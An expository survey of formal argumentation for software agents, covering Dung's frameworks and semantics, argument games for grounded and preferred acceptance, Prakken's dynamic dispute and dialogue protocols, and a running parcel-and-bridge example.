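# Argumentation protocols for resolving disagreement among software agents

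## Disagreement between software agents and how arguments are modelled

An argumentation protocol is a set of rules under which two or more parties exchange arguments until they agree or establish that they cannot. Here the parties are software agents, programs that hold their own information, draw conclusions from it and act on somebody's behalf. Research on these protocols began in artificial intelligence in the 1980s. It developed from work on reasoning with incomplete or contradictory information, and borrowed much from philosophy and computer models of legal dispute. Most of it is based on a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows show which argument counts against which.

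A small example will serve for much of what follows. Two agents, P and O, have to choose a route for a parcel, and four arguments bear on the choice:

- a: send the parcel over the bridge;
- b: the bridge is closed;
- c: the closure notice has expired;
- d: the city renewed the notice this morning.

One argument attacks another if it counts against it. Argument b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Agent P knows a and c, while agent O knows a, b and d. On its own, P has no objection to a and sends the parcel over the bridge, while O knows of the closure and rejects a, though neither has reasoned badly.

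P and O disagree because they have different information, and if each disclosed everything, the disagreement would disappear. Other disagreements survive full disclosure. *Quantifying Disagreement in Argument-based Reasoning* (Booth, Caminada and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of jurors who share the same information about a trial but differ on the verdict, because conflicting evidence can leave several reasonable positions open and they evaluate it differently. Agents can also disagree because they have different goals or values. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* describes two people debating whether to raise income tax. One supports the increase because it would promote social equality, and the other opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound, but neither withdraws because they rank equality and enterprise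 differently. Real disputes mix all of these sources of disagreement, and it matters which are present, since a protocol that only pools information can end the dispute about the bridge but may not resolve the one about tax.

### Dung's framework

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives the standard exact account of what it means for an argument to survive an exchange. It defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. In the parcel example, AR = {a, b, c, d} and attacks = {(b, a), (c, b), (d, c)}. This is the joint framework of P and O, which contains every argument and attack that either of them knows. P's private framework has two arguments and no attacks. O's has three arguments and the single attack (b, a).

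Dung deliberately ignored the internal structure of arguments, so his graphs lose some distinctions. One comes from the philosopher John Pollock, whose work Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* treats as the field's other foundation. Pollock distinguished rebutting arguments, which support the opposite conclusion, from undercutting arguments, which only break the link between a reason and its conclusion. For example, red lighting is no evidence that an object isn't red, but it undermines the inference from "it looks red" to "it is red". Argument c is undercutting, since an expired notice doesn't show that the bridge is open and only removes a reason for thinking it closed. Dung's graph uses the same arrow for both kinds. It also uses that arrow for both attacks on plans and attacks on beliefs. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), a proposal for settling moral disagreements among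 stakeholders, keeps these apart by separating practical arguments, which concern norms and carry values, from epistemic arguments, which concern the state of the world. Similarly, a concerns what to do, while b, c and d concern matters of fact. Dung's graph also has no arrow for support, where one argument counts in favour of another, though later researchers added one.

The abstraction allows a short chain of definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks that attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and every member is acceptable with respect to it.

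P's position, {a, c}, is conflict-free because a and c do not attack each other, and c defends a against b's attack. But in the joint framework d attacks c, and neither a nor c attacks d, so the set is not admissible. The admissible sets are the empty set, {d} and {b, d}.

An extension is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together under a stated rule, and the literature calls the rule a semantics. Dung defined several:

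- A complete extension is an admissible set that leaves out nothing acceptable with respect to it.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no bigger admissible set contains it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

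The grounded extension of a finite framework can be computed by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes, where F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. In the bridge example, F(∅) = {d} because only d has no attackers. Then F({d}) = {b, d} because d attacks the only attacker of b. Applying F again gives {b, d}, so this is the grounded extension.

The same result is easier to see with labels. In *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, Caminada labels every argument in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. In a complete labelling, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, out exactly when at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. In the parcel example, d has no attackers, so it is in, and c, which it attacks, is out. Since c is the only attacker of b, b is in and a is out, so the parcel should not go over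 the bridge.

Caminada proved that complete labellings correspond one to one with complete extensions, where each extension is the set of arguments labelled "in". The complete labellings whose sets of "in" arguments are maximal under set inclusion give the preferred extensions, and the one whose set of "undecided" arguments is maximal gives the grounded extension.

In the bridge example the choice of rule makes no difference. Dung proved that if a framework has no infinite chain in which each argument attacks the one before it, it has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite framework can have such a chain only if its attacks form a cycle. So when two agents apply any of these four rules to finite frameworks without cycles, they can disagree about what to accept only if their frameworks differ.

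### When one framework allows several answers

This changes when arguments attack each other in a circle. In the second recurring example, from Booth and colleagues, arguments A and B attack each other, and B also attacks C. One can think of A and B as contradictory reports and of C as a plan that only B counts against.

Suppose A is in. Then B has an attacker that is in, so B is out, and C, whose only attacker is out, is in. Suppose instead that A is out. That requires its only attacker B to be in, which puts C out. If A is undecided, B can be neither in (A would be out) nor out (A would be in), so B is undecided and C with it. There are therefore exactly three complete labellings:

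| Labelling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | out | in |
| 2 | out | in | out |
| 3 | undecided | undecided | undecided |

The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B}. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, which leaves the step-by-step construction with no argument to start from. If one agent adopts labelling 1 and another adopts labelling 2, each has a position that answers every attack on it, and nothing further in the graph gives either agent a reason to change. Caminada calls such a labelling a "subjective but reasonable point of view". The two agents are in the same situation as the jurors.

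Agents can also reach different conclusions by applying different rules to the same graph. Caminada discusses a puzzle about Lars, whose mother is Norwegian and whose father is Dutch. Both Norwegians and the Dutch like ice-skating. If nobody can hold both nationalities, "Lars likes skating because he is Norwegian" and "Lars likes skating because he is Dutch" attack each other. A cautious agent that accepts only what holds in every preferred extension concludes that Lars likes skating, because each preferred extension contains one of the two arguments. An agent that applies the same test to every complete extension concludes nothing about whether he likes skating, because one complete extension leaves both arguments undecided.

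Intuitively, the agent that reaches the conclusion seems right, and this is the usual argument for preferred semantics. Caminada is not persuaded, because the all-undecided labelling breaks no condition, and accepting less than it could is a weak reason to reject it. The conclusion about Lars also depends on assuming that one of the two arguments must be right. That is a form of the law of excluded middle, which a system with a third label has already given up as a general principle. The dispute remains open, and the number of semantics has grown. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, reviews seven besides Dung's complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics.

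Agents given the same arguments can reach different conclusions solely because they use different evaluation rules. In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) gave three agents a framework of five arguments, two of which attack themselves, and had them take a position on the other three. The agent using stage semantics, which does not require an accepted set to answer every attack, accepted all three. The agent using preferred semantics accepted two, and the agent using grounded semantics accepted none. Kampik and Nieves chose the self-attacking arguments to bring out the difference, so the example does not show how often this would happen in practice. It does show that a designer who wants agents to converge has to fix the evaluation rule in advance as well as the rules of exchange.

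Bench-Capon handles values similarly, attaching one to each argument and giving each agent a ranking of them. An attack succeeds unless the agent ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so each agent in effect deletes the arrows for failed attacks before it evaluates the graph. Suppose A and B in the three-argument example promote different values. An agent that ranks A's value higher drops B's attack on A and is left with labelling 1. An agent that ranks B's value higher drops A's attack on B and gets labelling 2, provided it does not also rank C's value above B's. The undecided position is no longer available to either agent, and they disagree more than they would without values.

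Agents with opposed values can still be guaranteed to agree on some arguments. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x. Without values, no non-empty set of these arguments is admissible. Now let y and z promote one value and x another. If an agent ranks x's value higher, the attack from z on x fails, so x is accepted. If it ranks the other value higher, the attack from x on y fails, so y defeats z, x's only attacker, and x is again accepted. Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable. Two parties to a moral dispute can both accept them without conceding anything about their priorities. Kampik and Nieves regard differences in values as a more applicable model of disagreement than differences in semantics, though they describe the existing applications, in democratic decision support and regulatory compliance, as somewhat academic.

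All this assumes that the agents agree about which arguments attack which, and they may not. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) covers the case in which each agent has its own attack relation over the same arguments and the group must merge them into one. In the experiment reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), human participants who followed the same dialogue declared different graphs of how its arguments were related. The distances between those graphs grew as the dialogue went on, as expected, since the graphs were also growing. The most frequently declared graph tended to be closer to the others than the average graph was, so there was a common reading, though not a unanimous one. Designers of software agents can avoid the problem by fixing what counts as an attack, for example by deriving attacks from logical contradiction, but agents that read arguments in ordinary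 language may still disagree.

### Inference and dialogue

Everything so far concerns inference, or what follows from a given stock of arguments. Prakken separates this from dialogue, the process by which agents put the stock together. In inference the information is fixed and all in one place, whereas in dialogue the participants hold different parts of it, do not reveal everything at the start, learn from each other, and may have private reasons for withholding information. During a dialogue, each agent can use inference privately to decide what it believes, and anyone can apply it to the public stock after each move to see which conclusions currently follow.

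Suppose P opens with a, O replies with b, P answers with c, and O answers with d. The labels after each move are these:

| Public stock | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | in | | | |
| a, b | out | in | | |
| a, b, c | in | out | in | |
| a, b, c, d | out | in | out | in |

The status of a changes with every move. Unlike in ordinary deductive logic, extra premises can cancel a conclusion here, because the inferences are rational only as long as no contrary information defeats them (Prakken 2018, *Commonsense Reasoning and Argumentation*). The outcome therefore depends on when the exchange stops. If O had not put forward d, the exchange would have ended after c, with a accepted and the parcel sent towards a closed bridge, even though no step of the inference was faulty. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) makes this dependence explicit in a two-player game. Each player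 has private rules, and a rule becomes common knowledge only when a player uses it in an argument. On each turn a player may put forward one argument or pass.

Dialogue can also break a tie that inference leaves unresolved. Dung opens with two people whose countries are at war. The first says that their governments cannot negotiate because the second's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that the non-recognition is mutual. The two arguments attack each other, just as A and B do, and neither side wins. Then the first speaker adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This new argument attacks the reply, nothing attacks it, and the framework now has a single preferred extension containing both of the first speaker's arguments. Dung summarises the principle with the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs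 best". The second speaker could still answer the terrorism charge, so a protocol must settle who may reply and when. It does so through the types of move it allows, called locutions, and usually a public record of what each side has committed itself to.

Whether a rule is good depends on the purpose of the conversation. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue in 1995 (table reproduced in Walton and Macagno, 2007, *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*). Persuasion starts from conflicting points of view and aims to resolve them. Negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and aims at a deal. Inquiry starts from general ignorance and seeks proof. Deliberation starts from a need to act and ends in a decision. Information-seeking passes knowledge to someone who lacks it. Eristic dialogue, such as a quarrel,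 expresses antagonism and reaches at best a provisional accommodation.

One type of dialogue often takes place within another. P and O are deliberating because they need a route for delivering a parcel. When O objects that the bridge is closed and P disputes this, they enter a persuasion dialogue. Once they have settled whether the bridge is open, they return to deliberating about the route.

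## Argument games that decide whether a claim stands

P and O argued about the bridge by attacking each other's last argument. Logicians have turned that pattern into a two-player game that tests a single argument in a known framework, which an agent can do without first working out a whole extension. Prakken traces the idea to the dialogue logic of Lorenzen and Lorenz, which predates argumentation frameworks. In their logic, a conclusion follows if its proponent can win a dispute about it whatever the opponent does. Lorenzen and Lorenz applied the idea only to ordinary deductive logic.

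### Winning a play and having a winning strategy

The proponent opens with the disputed argument. The opponent plays an argument that attacks it, the proponent responds with an argument that attacks the opponent's, and they alternate until one cannot move and loses. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, call this sequence of arguments a dispute.

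Winning one dispute does not show that a claim stands, because the opponent may have missed a better reply. In an example from Prakken, v and w both attack u, and t attacks v. If the opponent answers u with v, the proponent plays t and wins, since nothing attacks t. If the opponent answers with w instead, the proponent has no reply. So u does not stand, even though its proponent wins when the opponent plays v.

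A claim stands if the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that gives a reply to every legal move of the opponent and ends every dispute after finitely many moves, when the opponent has no legal move left. The strategy is a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice. The proponent must answer every attacker of an argument but needs only one answer to each, which mirrors the rules for labelling arguments in and out.

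### Two games that differ in one rule

Modgil and Caminada describe a game for grounded semantics and another for preferred semantics. In the versions compared here, both have the following rules:

1. The proponent opens with the argument under test, and the players then move in turn.
2. Every later move must attack the argument that the other player has just played.
3. The proponent may not reply with an argument that attacks itself, or that is in conflict, in either direction, with an argument the proponent has already played in the dispute.
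4. A player with no legal move loses the dispute.

The grounded and preferred games differ only in who may repeat an argument within a dispute. Only the opponent may do so in the grounded game, and only the proponent may in the preferred game.

Modgil and Caminada state that, in the grounded game on a finite framework, the proponent has a winning strategy for x exactly when x is in the grounded extension. This is because the extension is built in rounds, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks. If x enters in round five, every attacker of x has an attacker that entered in round four or earlier, and the proponent plays that one. Each further reply comes from an earlier round, so the proponent never needs to repeat an argument and eventually plays one with no attackers.

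Conversely, if the proponent has a winning strategy for x, then x is in the grounded extension. The opponent may play any attacker, so the proponent can win a dispute only by playing an argument with no attackers, and such an argument is in the grounded extension. The proponent's previous argument is in it too, because the strategy has a successful answer to each of its attackers, and the same reasoning applies to each of the proponent's earlier arguments back to x. The proponent may not repeat an argument because one that can be defended only by relying on itself never enters the extension.

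In the preferred game, x belongs to some preferred extension of a finite framework exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy whose arguments, collected from all its disputes, are conflict-free. To show that x is in a preferred extension, it is enough to find an admissible set containing x, because every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension. The proponent's arguments in such a strategy form an admissible set because they do not conflict and they answer every attack on any of them. Conversely, if the proponent knows an admissible set containing x, they can answer every attack from within it until the opponent has no unused attackers left. In this game, a defence may return to its starting point, but the opponent may not repeat an attack, because the proponent has already answered it.

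The proponent's arguments from all the disputes must not attack one another, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose x has two attackers, and the proponent answers one with y and the other with z. Argument m attacks y, argument n attacks z, and m and n attack each other. In the dispute over y, the opponent plays m, the proponent replies with n, and the opponent cannot repeat m. In the dispute over z, the opponent plays n, the proponent replies with m, and the opponent cannot repeat n. The proponent has won both disputes, but it relied on n in one and m in the other, and no single position can contain both. The grounded game needs no such check, because there the opponent could repeat m or n.

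### The two examples played out

In the bridge example, P would naturally defend a. P plays a, O plays b, P plays c, and O plays d. Nothing attacks d, so P loses. Neither player had a choice of moves or a reason to repeat an argument, so both games give the same result, and a is neither in the grounded extension nor in any preferred extension. If O defends b instead, P answers with c, O plays d, and P has no reply. This agrees with the labelling, in which b and d are in.

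In the three-argument example, A and B attack each other and B also attacks C. The proponent plays A, and the opponent must answer with B. The only attacker of B is A. In the grounded game the proponent may not play it again and loses. In the preferred game the proponent plays A again, the opponent may not play B again, and the proponent wins. The other two arguments fare the same way:

| Argument tested | Grounded game | Preferred game |
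|---|---|---|
| A | A, B: proponent loses | A, B, A: proponent wins |
| B | B, A: proponent loses | B, A, B: proponent wins |
| C | C, B, A, B: proponent loses | C, B, A: proponent wins |

In the preferred game, the proponent can defend argument A by citing A itself, which seems circular. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, explains this by reading the game as a Socratic discussion. The proponent claims to hold a reasonable position in which A is in. The opponent points out that B, which attacks A, must then be out, and asks why. The proponent answers that B is out because A is in. Asking again would be pointless because the proponent has already answered. The proponent has shown that the position is coherent, but not that anyone else should adopt it.

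In the preferred game, an agent defending A and an agent defending B can each win, so the game does not settle the conflict between the two claims. In the grounded game, neither claim stands. The grounded game suits designers who want agents to act only on claims that can be defended without circularity, while the preferred game suits those who want to know whether a dissenting agent's position is tenable at all.

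A stricter test is whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension. In the procedure Modgil and Caminada describe, the players exchange admissible sets. The proponent offers an admissible set containing the disputed argument, and the opponent answers with one that conflicts with that set. The proponent must then find another admissible set that contains the argument and is compatible with the opponent's. The opponent can try to enlarge its set so that it also conflicts with the proponent's new set, or start again with a different one. For A, the proponent offers {A} and the opponent offers {B}. No admissible set containing A is compatible with {B}, so A fails.

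### What the games cost and what they explain

*Winning by Numbers*, by Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher, describes a game without repetition rules. Two players take turns moving a pebble from an argument to one of its attackers, and a player who cannot move loses. The paper proves that an argument is in under the grounded labelling exactly when the player about to move from it loses under best play, out exactly when that player wins, and undecided exactly when neither can force a win. In the bridge example, the pebble moves from a to b, c and d, and the player who has to move from d loses. In the three-argument example, a pebble starting at A moves back and forth between A and B for ever. The grounded game counts this endless exchange as a loss for the proponent, while the preferred game counts it as a loss for the opponent.

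Bowers and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the whole grounded labelling in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. Playing the game can take far longer. For example, a game might have ten stages, where the opponent chooses between two attackers at each stage and the proponent has the same reply to both. The framework has 31 arguments and 40 attacks, but the strategy tree contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 disputes because it repeats the rest of the defence on every branch. Caminada leaves such tree-based games out of his main survey for this reason.

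Later games avoid the repetition. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* replaces the tree with a single discussion, which proves the claim if the proponent wins it. The number of moves grows only linearly with the size of the set of arguments that the discussion builds up to defend the claim. Prakken reports that Wu proved a similar result for a version of the preferred game in which the opponent may go back and attack any earlier move of the proponent. One completed play won by the proponent then shows that a winning strategy exists, since the opponent could have tried every attack within it.

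If an algorithm can label the graph directly, the only remaining reason to play a game is to explain the result. Caminada gives the example of a program that recommends a medicine to a doctor. The doctor objects that the medicine could have side effects because the patient is diabetic, and the program cites recent studies that found these effects to be minor. The doctor would learn much less from being told that the recommendation is in the grounded extension. Shortening a game can remove the explanation. Modgil and Caminada describe a faster preferred game in which the opponent may not play any argument that the proponent's arguments already attack. In the game for A, the proponent wins immediately, because A attacks B and the opponent has nothing else to play. The answer is correct, but the dispute no longer includes the objection to A or the reply to it.

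### Disputes in which new arguments appear

In the games described so far, the framework is complete before play begins. In an actual dispute, agents introduce information as they go, and what matters is who won that dispute, not who could have won a possible one. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, studies how these conditions affect the rules. He evaluates a protocol against everything the players have said and whatever they agreed on at the start. Depending on the application, this can include arguments that follow from their statements but that neither player has put forward.

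A protocol is sound if, whenever the proponent wins, the opening argument is provable from the information available at that point. An argument is provable if the proponent would have a winning strategy in the ordinary game played with that information. A protocol is fair if, whenever the opening argument becomes provable, the proponent can win every continuation in which nobody adds information. The proponent need not be winning already at that moment, since there may still be objections to answer. For technical reasons, fairness covers only proofs with finitely many branches.

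These conditions would be easy to meet if all the information were available from the start, but they can fail when it is not, as a variation on the parcel example shows. Suppose both agents know that the van weighs four tonnes, and the protocol allows only one reply to each move. P plays a, and O answers that the bridge is closed. This time P replies that the closure notice has expired because the city replaced it on Monday with a three-tonne weight limit. O knows of nothing against that reply, so it cannot move and P wins. But P's reply has also created a new argument against a, that the van is too heavy for the bridge, and nothing either agent has said answers it. O could not have used this argument before P mentioned the weight limit, and it has already made its only permitted reply to a. The protocol is therefore unsound. Prakken's own example has the same structure.

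Letting players go back and try another reply does not fully solve the problem if they can do so only within the current line of argument. In another of Prakken's examples, the opponent defeats one of the proponent's lines by asserting a fact. The proponent starts a new line that relies on the same fact, and the opponent then denies it. That denial defeats the opponent's earlier objection, so the original claim is now provable. But the proponent may not return to the earlier line, which makes the protocol unfair.

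Prakken's remedy, which he calls liberal dispute, lets a player reply to any of the other player's earlier moves as long as the reply is relevant. He labels a move "in" if all the replies made to it so far are "out", and labels it "out" otherwise. A reply is relevant if it changes the label of the opening move. In the parcel dispute, O may go back and answer move a with the weight limit, which turns a from "in" to "out", and P has no reply. A player wins when it is the other player's turn and that player has no legal move based on what both have said.

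Prakken proves that every protocol of this kind is sound and fair. Soundness holds because, if the proponent has won, the opening move is in, so every reply to it is out and has a reply from the proponent that is in, and so on down to moves that the opponent cannot answer. Those moves form a winning strategy. Fairness holds because a proponent whose claim is provable can keep playing from a winning strategy. The opponent can still attack moves that the proponent made outside that strategy, but there are only finitely many of these and each attack uses one up, so the opponent must eventually attack the strategy itself, and loses. Letting players jump between branches may make the debate less focused, which Prakken accepts in exchange for fairness.

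Several earlier systems used a simpler solution, in which the agents say what they like and the system then computes whether the claim follows from everything said. This is sound and fair by definition. Prakken objects that it does the work twice, that people using the system would find the verdict hard to follow, and that it leaves no reason to have rules about replies, since the players might as well say anything to each other. For software agents, the first objection is weak once they have built the graph, because an algorithm can label it quickly. The second matters more where people have to accept the outcome.

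Soundness depends on what the players have said, so if the opponent O never plays d, the proponent P's win with a is sound even though the bridge is closed.

### What the games leave out

In the ordinary games, both players can see the whole framework, so neither can learn anything from the other. Modgil and Caminada advise programmers to implement these games as a single recursive procedure, without two players. P and O could each run that procedure on the joint framework and reach the same answer, so they need to communicate only to get the joint framework.

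When the relevant rules are public, it is reasonable to assume that agents share an argument graph. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) uses a shared graph to settle which vehicle has right of way. Its example has three arguments: "I have right of way", "I am an ambulance" and "I am a fire rescue truck". The ambulance argument attacks the other two, and the fire truck argument attacks only the claim to right of way. A vehicle may use an argument only if it is true of that vehicle. If an ambulance asks a fire truck to give way, the truck replies that it is a fire truck, the ambulance replies that it is an ambulance, and the truck must yield. Raymond and colleagues generate explanations from such exchanges. In their experiment, people had to steer past software agents without colliding, and explanations improved their performance more when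 the rules were more complex.

Dynamic disputes do not use a fixed graph, but their only moves are still arguments. Nobody can ask for a reason, concede a point or withdraw a claim, and an opponent who runs out of moves loses without having accepted anything. Prakken illustrates these limits with a conversation between Paul and Olga. Paul says that his car is safer than hers. Olga asks why, and he says that it has an airbag. She concedes this but denies that the airbag makes the car safe, citing newspaper reports of airbags that went off without cause. When Prakken reduces the exchange to arguments and counterarguments, Olga's question and concession are lost, so Paul cannot point out later that she conceded that his car has an airbag.

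## What a dialogue protocol consists of

To keep Olga's question and her concession, a protocol needs other kinds of move besides arguments, and a record of what each side has granted. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) reviews the systems that philosophers and computer scientists had built for such conversations and describes the parts they share. He treats a dialogue as a game and covers only its rules, leaving strategy to each agent.

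### The parts of a dialogue system

A dialogue system has two languages. The topic language contains the statements that the agents can dispute, such as "the bridge is closed", together with the negation of each. The communication language contains the locutions, the types of move that an agent can make with those statements. Six are common, though authors give them different names:

- claim s: the speaker asserts s;
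- why s: the speaker asks for reasons to believe s;
- argue: the speaker gives reasons for a statement;
- concede s: the speaker admits s;
- retract s: the speaker gives up any commitment to s;
- question s: the speaker asks for another agent's opinion on s.

Effect rules specify how each locution changes the speaker's commitment store. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the store, retracting a statement removes it, and asking why changes nothing. Arguing adds the argument's premises and, in some systems, its conclusion. This difference matters for counterarguments, because the speaker has often not yet claimed their conclusions.

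The protocol is a function that takes the dialogue so far and returns the set of legal next moves. The dialogue ends when this set is empty. Some systems define a separate turn-taking rule that determines who may move. Some also have a context, a body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a legal case. Every system needs a logic that determines what counts as an argument.

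Outcome rules determine the result of a dialogue, which in a persuasion dialogue is who wins and who loses. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the result depends on the players' commitments. With two players, the proponent wins once the opponent concedes the topic, and the opponent wins once the proponent retracts it. In other systems a player can lose without giving in, just as a court can convict a defendant who maintains their innocence throughout the trial.

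This way of defining a dialogue goes back to the logician Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* appeared in 1970. *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (Mackenzie, 2011) explains that Hamblin saw the task as picking out the legal dialogues from all possible ones. For example, the rule that questions must be answered excludes any dialogue whose second-last event is a question, unless the last event is another participant's answer. The theory did not refer to beliefs. In 1979, Mackenzie developed a game called DC. In DC, silence implies consent, so a claim enters the hearer's commitment store as well as the speaker's and stays there until the hearer challenges it. DC has no winner and does little to keep the players on the subject, since one can claim p and the other can respond by claiming an unrelated q. *Modelling dialogues using argumentation* (Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, 2000) adapted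 DC for software agents. Each agent reasons from a private knowledge base and both agents' public commitment stores, and each move has three rules. When an agent asserts s, the rationality rule requires it to have an argument for s that withstands the counterarguments it can construct. The dialogue rule allows the other agent to accept s, assert the opposite or challenge s, and the update rule adds s to the speaker's store.

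Commitment stores are still in use. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) follows Hamblin's version and adds a shared store for what the whole group has agreed. When the dialogue ends, all non-conflicting commitments in the individual stores go into the shared store, so here too silence counts as agreement.

### Attacks and surrenders

Many of these systems leave it unclear which move answers which. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, makes this explicit. A move has a number, a player, a locution and a target, which is the earlier move it replies to. Only the opening move has no target. Every later move must either attack or surrender to one earlier move by the other player, which need not be the latest. The locutions have these replies:

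| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim s | why s | concede s |
| why s | argue for s | retract s |
| argue A | why s, if s is a premise of A; argue B, if B defeats A | concede s, if s is a premise or the conclusion of A |
| concede s | none | none |
| retract s | none | none |

An argument defeats another if its attack succeeds, which can depend on the relative strength of the two arguments. Agents cannot reply to a concession or retraction because these moves end a line of dispute.

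Under every protocol in the framework, players also cannot reply to themselves, make the same reply to the same move twice, or surrender a point and then attack it in the same place. In the protocols that Prakken bases on the table, a dialogue opens with a claim or an argument.

Each claim, challenge or argument is either in or out. It is in if all the attacking replies to it are out, so a move with no replies is in. This rule comes from Prakken's 2001 disputes, which consisted only of arguments. A move is now also in if the other player has surrendered to it. Surrendering to an argument requires conceding its conclusion, so conceding one premise is not enough. The proponent is currently winning if the opening move is in, and the opponent if it is out.

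The calculation resembles the labelling of an argumentation framework, except that it applies to moves and counts a request for reasons as an attack. It also gives a result at every point in the dialogue, which Prakken wanted because real disputes rarely end with a player running out of moves. If players could lose only by giving in, a stubborn player could keep talking until the other got tired.

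As in 2001, an attacking move is relevant if it changes the status of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if attacking the same point instead would have changed that status. From 2005, Prakken calls protocols with this test "relevant". He had previously called them "liberal", a term he now uses for protocols without the test. The test depends only on the structure of the dialogue, so, as Prakken notes, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could pass it.

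### The bridge dispute as a dialogue

Arguments in this framework have premises and conclusions, so the four arguments about the parcel need some detail. The table below uses the short forms in brackets.

- a: the parcel should go over the bridge (over), since that is the shortest route (shortest);
- b: the parcel should not go over the bridge (not over), since there is a closure notice (notice);
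- c: the notice is no reason to avoid the bridge (void), since it has expired (expired);
- d: the notice has not expired (not expired), since the city renewed it this morning (renewed).

Suppose both agents think a closure notice matters more than distance, so b defeats a but a does not defeat b. P is the proponent, and the protocol requires every move to be relevant.

| Move | Replies to | P's commitments | O's commitments | Currently winning |
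|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: claim over | none | over | none | P |
| O2: why over | P1 | over | none | O |
| P3: argue a | O2 | over, shortest | none | P |
| O4: argue b | P3 | over, shortest | not over, notice | O |
| P5: argue c | O4 | over, shortest, void, expired | not over, notice | P |
| O6: argue d | P5 | over, shortest, void, expired | not over, notice, not expired, renewed | O |
| P7: concede renewed | O6 | over, shortest, void, expired, renewed | not over, notice, not expired, renewed | O |
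| P8: retract over | O2 | shortest, void, expired, renewed | not over, notice, not expired, renewed | O |

After O6, we can work out the status of each move by going backwards from the end of the dialogue. O6 has no reply, so it is in and P5 is out. That puts O4 in, P3 out, O2 in and P1 out, so O is winning. P could still ask why O believes that the city renewed the notice, which would put P ahead until O answered. Instead, P concedes the point.

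P then retracts its original claim in reply to O2, where O asked for reasons. Because P has surrendered to O2, O2 stays in and P1 stays out, whatever either agent says later. P therefore has no relevant move left, and the dialogue ends with O as the winner. If O had not known about the renewal, it could have replied to P1 after P5 by conceding "over", and P would have won.

At the end, P is still committed to the statement that the notice has expired. P could retract it only if O had challenged it ("why expired"), but O attacked with an argument instead. Prakken calls commitments in his system "sticky" and thinks this will encourage rational agents to be careful about what they claim. But it causes trouble under an extra rule he considers, which requires each player's commitments to be consistent. P could then not concede that the notice is still in force, even if O had convinced it, because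 P would still be committed to "expired".

The consistency rule can also make a player lose a dispute that it should win. In one of Prakken's examples, the proponent supports a premise with s, and the opponent challenges s. The proponent then supports the premise with something else, but later needs an argument that uses "not s". It cannot make that argument while it is committed to s, and it cannot retract s because the premise now has other support, so the retraction would not affect the outcome. Prakken attributes this problem to the fact that a reply affects one earlier move, while a commitment applies to the whole dialogue.

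Other designs handle inconsistent or unsupported commitments differently. Mackenzie's DC allows a player's commitments to become inconsistent, but the other player can demand that the player resolve the inconsistency. Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* makes a store depend on the whole exchange. If O asks why the bridge is the shortest route, "shortest" leaves P's store. If P answers with a reason, the store gains that reason and the rule that leads from it to "shortest", but "shortest" does not return as a premise.

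Modgil also addresses the assumption that both agents rank closure above distance. Prakken's framework takes such rankings as given, so P and O could not argue about this one. Modgil adds a "prefer" move that lets an agent argue that one argument is stronger than another. In his example, one agent cites a CNN forecast that London will be dry and another cites a BBC forecast of rain. They then argue about which broadcaster is more reliable, and the answer determines which forecast prevails.

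### Strict and liberal protocols

Protocols differ in how much freedom they give players. A unique-reply protocol allows at most one reply to each move, while a multiple-reply protocol lets players go back and try a different reply. In a unique-move protocol, the turn passes after every move. In an immediate-response protocol, it passes as soon as the speaker becomes the current winner.

The bridge dialogue would break a unique-reply rule because P replies to O2 twice, first with argument a and then with a retraction. Under such a rule, P could not have withdrawn its claim after arguing for it.

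Strict rules save time and keep the discussion on one line, but an agent can lose because of a mistake. Suppose O answers argument a by asking why the bridge is the shortest route. P has no evidence and retracts the premise, though the lack of a toll is another good reason to use the bridge. Under a unique-reply protocol, P has already used its only reply to O2, so it loses without being able to give this reason. Strict rules can also be unfair when nobody makes a mistake. In the earlier example of the weight limit, O had used its only reply before P revealed the information that would have supported a better one.

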